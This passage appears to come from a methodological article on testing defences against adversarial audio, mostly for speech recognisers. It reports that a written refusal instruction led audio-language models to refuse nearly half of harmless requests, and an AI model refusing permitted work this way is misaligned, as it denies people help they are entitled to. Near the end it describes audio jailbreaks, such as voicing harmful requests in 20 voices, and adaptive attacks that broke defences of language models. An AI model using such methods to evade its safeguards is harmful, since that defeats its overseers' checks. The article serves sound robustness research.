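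The combination attack used nearly the same loss as Tramèr and colleagues' attack but did much worse. They couldn't find out why, because Yang and colleagues hadn't released its code. Tramèr and colleagues had expected to need separate weights for the two parts of the loss, but equal weights worked.

### Checking the attack before judging the defence

The segment and concatenation attacks worked on pieces of the recording, although the defence's decision depended on all of it. An adaptive attack should compute its gradient through everything that affects the decision. The published attack on Dompteur does not, because it treats the filter's mask as fixed even though the attacker can change it.

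The loss should also measure what the attacker wants. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. The intelligibility formula STOI was not consistent in Schwarzer and colleagues' attack on denoisers, where listeners did not hear the target sentence in outputs that scored well. Such faults are easier to find in a simple loss, because each extra term adds a weight to tune and another possible reason for failure.

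Researchers can then check the search's progress by plotting the loss at each step. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises trying smaller steps if the loss doesn't mostly fall. In an untargeted attack, which tries to raise the loss for the correct words, the loss should mostly rise instead. Prescott and colleagues used this check to discover that their straight-through attack on neural codecs was weak.

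Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether more attacks succeed. One of the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke shows how much the attack's settings can matter, and why it proves little when extra steps stop helping. The defence combined several classifiers, and its designers had reported 48% accuracy under attack.

| Change to the attack | Classifier's accuracy |
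|---|---|
| Original attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

Running the search beyond 250 steps made no difference, so the classifier would have looked robust on 10% of the images in a plot of accuracy against steps. Eisenhofer and colleagues relied on a similar plot to argue that longer attacks on Dompteur wouldn't help. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten random starting points for each input, but the published attack on Dompteur apparently used none.

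Attack settings can also interact. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes a defence meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images. Its designers tested a new loss and a higher learning rate separately, and so missed a weakness that appeared when an attacker used both.

### Raising the limit until the attack succeeds

Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack with no limit on the perturbation should reach 100% success, since it can simply turn the input into a genuine example of what the attacker wants. If it doesn't, the attack's search method is failing. They therefore recommend plotting the success rate against the permitted size of the perturbation, up to the size at which every attack succeeds.

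Dompteur's evaluation fails this check, because the attack failed on all 50 recordings at the strictest filter setting even though Eisenhofer and colleagues set no limit on the perturbation. A successful input almost certainly existed for each recording. The attacker could have replaced the recording with a clear voice saying "send secret financial report", and Dompteur got only about 8% of words wrong in ordinary speech at that setting. The failures therefore show that the search didn't find an available solution.

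The spoken command would be obvious to anyone listening, so its existence doesn't refute Dompteur's claim, but it is a better starting point for the search. The attack that broke the image defence began with a heavily distorted image that already fooled the classifier and moved it back towards the original. An attacker could do the same against Dompteur, starting from the spoken command and gradually moving it towards the original recording while keeping the transcript the same. There appears to be no published test of this.

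A gradient-free attack is another useful check. It chooses changes to the input using only the system's output, so abrupt jumps in a filter hinder it less than they hinder a gradient-based attack. It normally does worse than a white-box attack, which has more information. If it does better, gradient masking is a likely reason.

Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size shows whether the attack does more than make the recording noisy. In the codec study, random noise capped at 0.02 left Whisper's word error rate at 6.1%, while the ordinary attack on the undefended recogniser raised it to 95.5%. If an adaptive attack does no more damage than random noise, the search has probably failed. This comparison is not very informative for targeted attacks, because random noise will almost never produce a chosen sentence.

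Dompteur's test passes some checks. The attack succeeded on every recording when the filter was weak, which shows the attack's code worked. Eisenhofer and colleagues also kept the best result for each recording across four learning rates, instead of reporting results only for the learning rate with the best average. Carlini and colleagues recommend this because different attacks may succeed on different inputs. They also warn that their checklist can't certify a defence, since a weak defence could pass every item.

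### When a stronger filter seems to make attacks quieter

A perception-based defence aims to make attacks audible, so its test has to measure success and audibility together. Averaging the noise over only the successful attacks can give the wrong answer, because which recordings succeed changes with the strength of the defence.

Suppose attacks on three recordings succeed with SNRs of 10, 4 and −2 dB, an average of 4 dB. A stricter filter makes the first two attacks 3 dB noisier and stops the third. The remaining SNRs are 7 and 1 dB, which still average 4 dB even though both attacks are noisier.

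In Dompteur's results at the smallest learning rate, raising the filter's margin from 6 to 9 dB reduced the number of successful attacks from ten to four. Their average SNRseg rose from 1.21 to 1.50 dB, as if the stricter filter had made attacks slightly quieter, but the SNRseg of the quietest one fell from 5.53 to 3.23 dB. The average probably rose because attacks on the recordings that needed the most noise now failed and were no longer counted in it.

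One remedy is to compare only recordings on which the attack succeeded in both conditions. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the recordings that the defence protected best. A more complete measure keeps every recording in the denominator:

$$R(a) = \frac{\text{recordings attacked successfully with audibility at most } a}{\text{all recordings attacked}}$$

A failed attack counts as a failure at every level of audibility, so it always stays in the result. Plotting $R(a)$ against $a$ gives a curve for each defence, and a lower curve means a better defence. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) makes a similar argument for curves in image research, where papers often report incompatible measures, such as a success rate at one limit or a median perturbation size.

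Even the published summary of Dompteur's results gives a few points on these curves. If an attack counts only when its SNRseg is at least 5 dB, none of the 50 recordings counts at a margin of 9 dB, but at least one does at 6 dB.

Separate figures for success and audibility can't replace this measure. If an attack succeeds on 80% of recordings and listeners fail to notice it on 50%, it could both succeed and go unnoticed on anywhere from 30% to 50% of recordings, depending on how many of the unnoticed attacks succeed.

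### Making the attack as quiet as possible

The noise left by a successful attack depends on how hard the attacker tried to remove it. Yang and colleagues also attacked a defence that rounds every sample to a multiple of 256. They made the perturbation a multiple of 256 so it would survive the rounding. The attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of recordings, and they wrote that the extra noise was too small for people to notice.

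Their own measurements suggest otherwise. On audiobook recordings, the perturbation's peak rose from −36 to −11 dB relative to the speech, more than a quarter of the speech's peak. The later WaveGuard study attacked much coarser rounding on the same recogniser, using a straight-through gradient and repeatedly lowering the cap on the perturbation, which peaked at only about −37 dB. This attack succeeded somewhat less often, at 81%, and used different recordings, but the gap is large enough to show that most of the earlier noise came from the earlier attack's design.

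For a perception-based defence, the attacker should minimise audibility while sending the gradient through the defence. Using the masking penalty of Qin and colleagues, the objective would be

$$\text{minimise } \; \ell(D(x+\delta),\,t) + \alpha\,\ell_\theta(x,\delta)$$

where $D$ is the defence's processing and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty $\ell_\theta$. As in the original attack, the search could first find any perturbation that works, then raise $\alpha$ and keep the least audible success.

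The attacker has to compute the thresholds in this penalty from the original recording. If they came from the altered recording, as they must in Dompteur's filter, a loud burst of the attacker's noise would raise the threshold around it, and other parts of the perturbation would count as hidden under that burst.

Listeners should make the final judgement, because an attack optimised to reduce the penalty may exploit its errors. They need to hear attacks made from the same recordings against the defended and undefended systems, along with clean clips to show how often they report noise that isn't there. Chen, Lu and colleagues came closest to this in the AdvReverb study, but they didn't test the full Dompteur system.

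### What 50 attempts can show

Dompteur's two strictest results in the main comparison were two successes in 50 and none in 50. A sample of this size is still consistent with a substantial success rate, so these results are not near-proof that attacks are impossible.

If an attack works on a share $p$ of recordings, the chance that it fails on 50 randomly chosen ones is $(1-p)^{50}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce no successes at least 5% of the time is

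$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

so no successes in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts. To bring the limit below 1%, researchers would need 299 attempts without a success.

Two successes in 50 give an observed rate of 4% (95% confidence interval about 0.5% to 14%), so the two settings may not differ in strength. Both tests used the same 50 recordings, and the results differed only in two attacks, which worked at 12 dB but not at 14 dB. If the settings were equally hard to attack, each of those two attacks would be as likely to work only at 14 dB as only at 12 dB, and both would work only at 12 dB a quarter of the time.

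A low success rate offers less protection when the attacker can try again. If 4% of recordings work and the attacker tries 20 chosen at random, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.96^{20}$, or about 56%. Each attempt on a copy of the recogniser takes only computing time, and the victim hears only the recording that worked.

These intervals apply to the attack that the researchers ran, on recordings and target phrases like the ones they chose, and don't allow for a better attack. The segment attack on temporal dependency succeeded once in 50 attempts, which gives an interval from about 0.05% to 11%. Tramèr and colleagues later succeeded every time with a better attack. Running the segment attack on thousands of recordings would have given a narrower interval near 2%, but it wouldn't have shown that the defence didn't work.

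### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

Weak adaptive tests are still common outside audio. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) broke 12 recent defences for language models, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks in which users try to make these models break their safety rules. It recommends testing defences against attackers who adapt the sound itself, instead of against a fixed set of harmful prompts. An experiment on ten open models supports this recommendation. In one attack, a synthetic voice read a jailbreak prompt. In another, it spoke a harmful request in 20 ways, varying features such as accent, emotion, age and speed, and the attack counted as a success if any version worked.

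| Defence | Jailbreak prompt read aloud | Best of 20 voices | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield, which screens the audio first | 0.4% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| A written instruction to refuse harmful requests | 7.3% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield makes hardly any difference against an attacker who tries different voices, although it looks almost perfect when tested with the fixed prompt. The written instruction holds up much better, but with it, the models refuse nearly half of all harmless requests.

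Even the 20-voice attack is a mild test, because it uses no gradient and no knowledge of the defence. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no adaptive white-box attacks and didn't measure how natural or suspicious the audio sounded.

In *MUTE*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran an adaptive attack on seven methods of protecting a voice. Here the defender, rather than the attacker, adds a perturbation to a recording, so that software can't use it to make a convincing video of a talking face. The attacker tries to remove the perturbation. An automatic score measures how well the lips match the speech, so a lower score means better protection.

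The attacker adds a correction to the protected recording and smooths its spectrum. It searches for the correction in 80 steps of one fixed size, aiming for the clean recording, which a real attacker wouldn't have. The lip-sync score was 5.66 for unprotected speech. MUTE lowered it to 1.33, and the adaptive attack raised it back to 4.27, undoing about two-thirds of the protection. The other six methods ended between 4.78 and 4.93, so MUTE still protected best.

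Running the attack on every method is more informative than running it on MUTE alone. The attack did more damage to each method than any of the four ready-made filters and denoisers that Kim and colleagues tried, as an adaptive attack should. But they describe only one step size and one number of steps, so it isn't clear whether the search had converged.

The clean recordings can be used to check whether the attacker's search was too weak. MUTE changes each sample by at most 0.004, and the attacker's correction has the same limit, so the difference between the clean and protected recordings is an allowed correction. Adding it would cancel the perturbation exactly, and the result would differ from clean speech only by the smoothing. Kim and colleagues could smooth the clean recordings, make videos from them and measure the lip-sync score. If the score were well above 4.27, the search would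 have missed a better solution within its limits, and MUTE's remaining protection would be partly due to the weak search.
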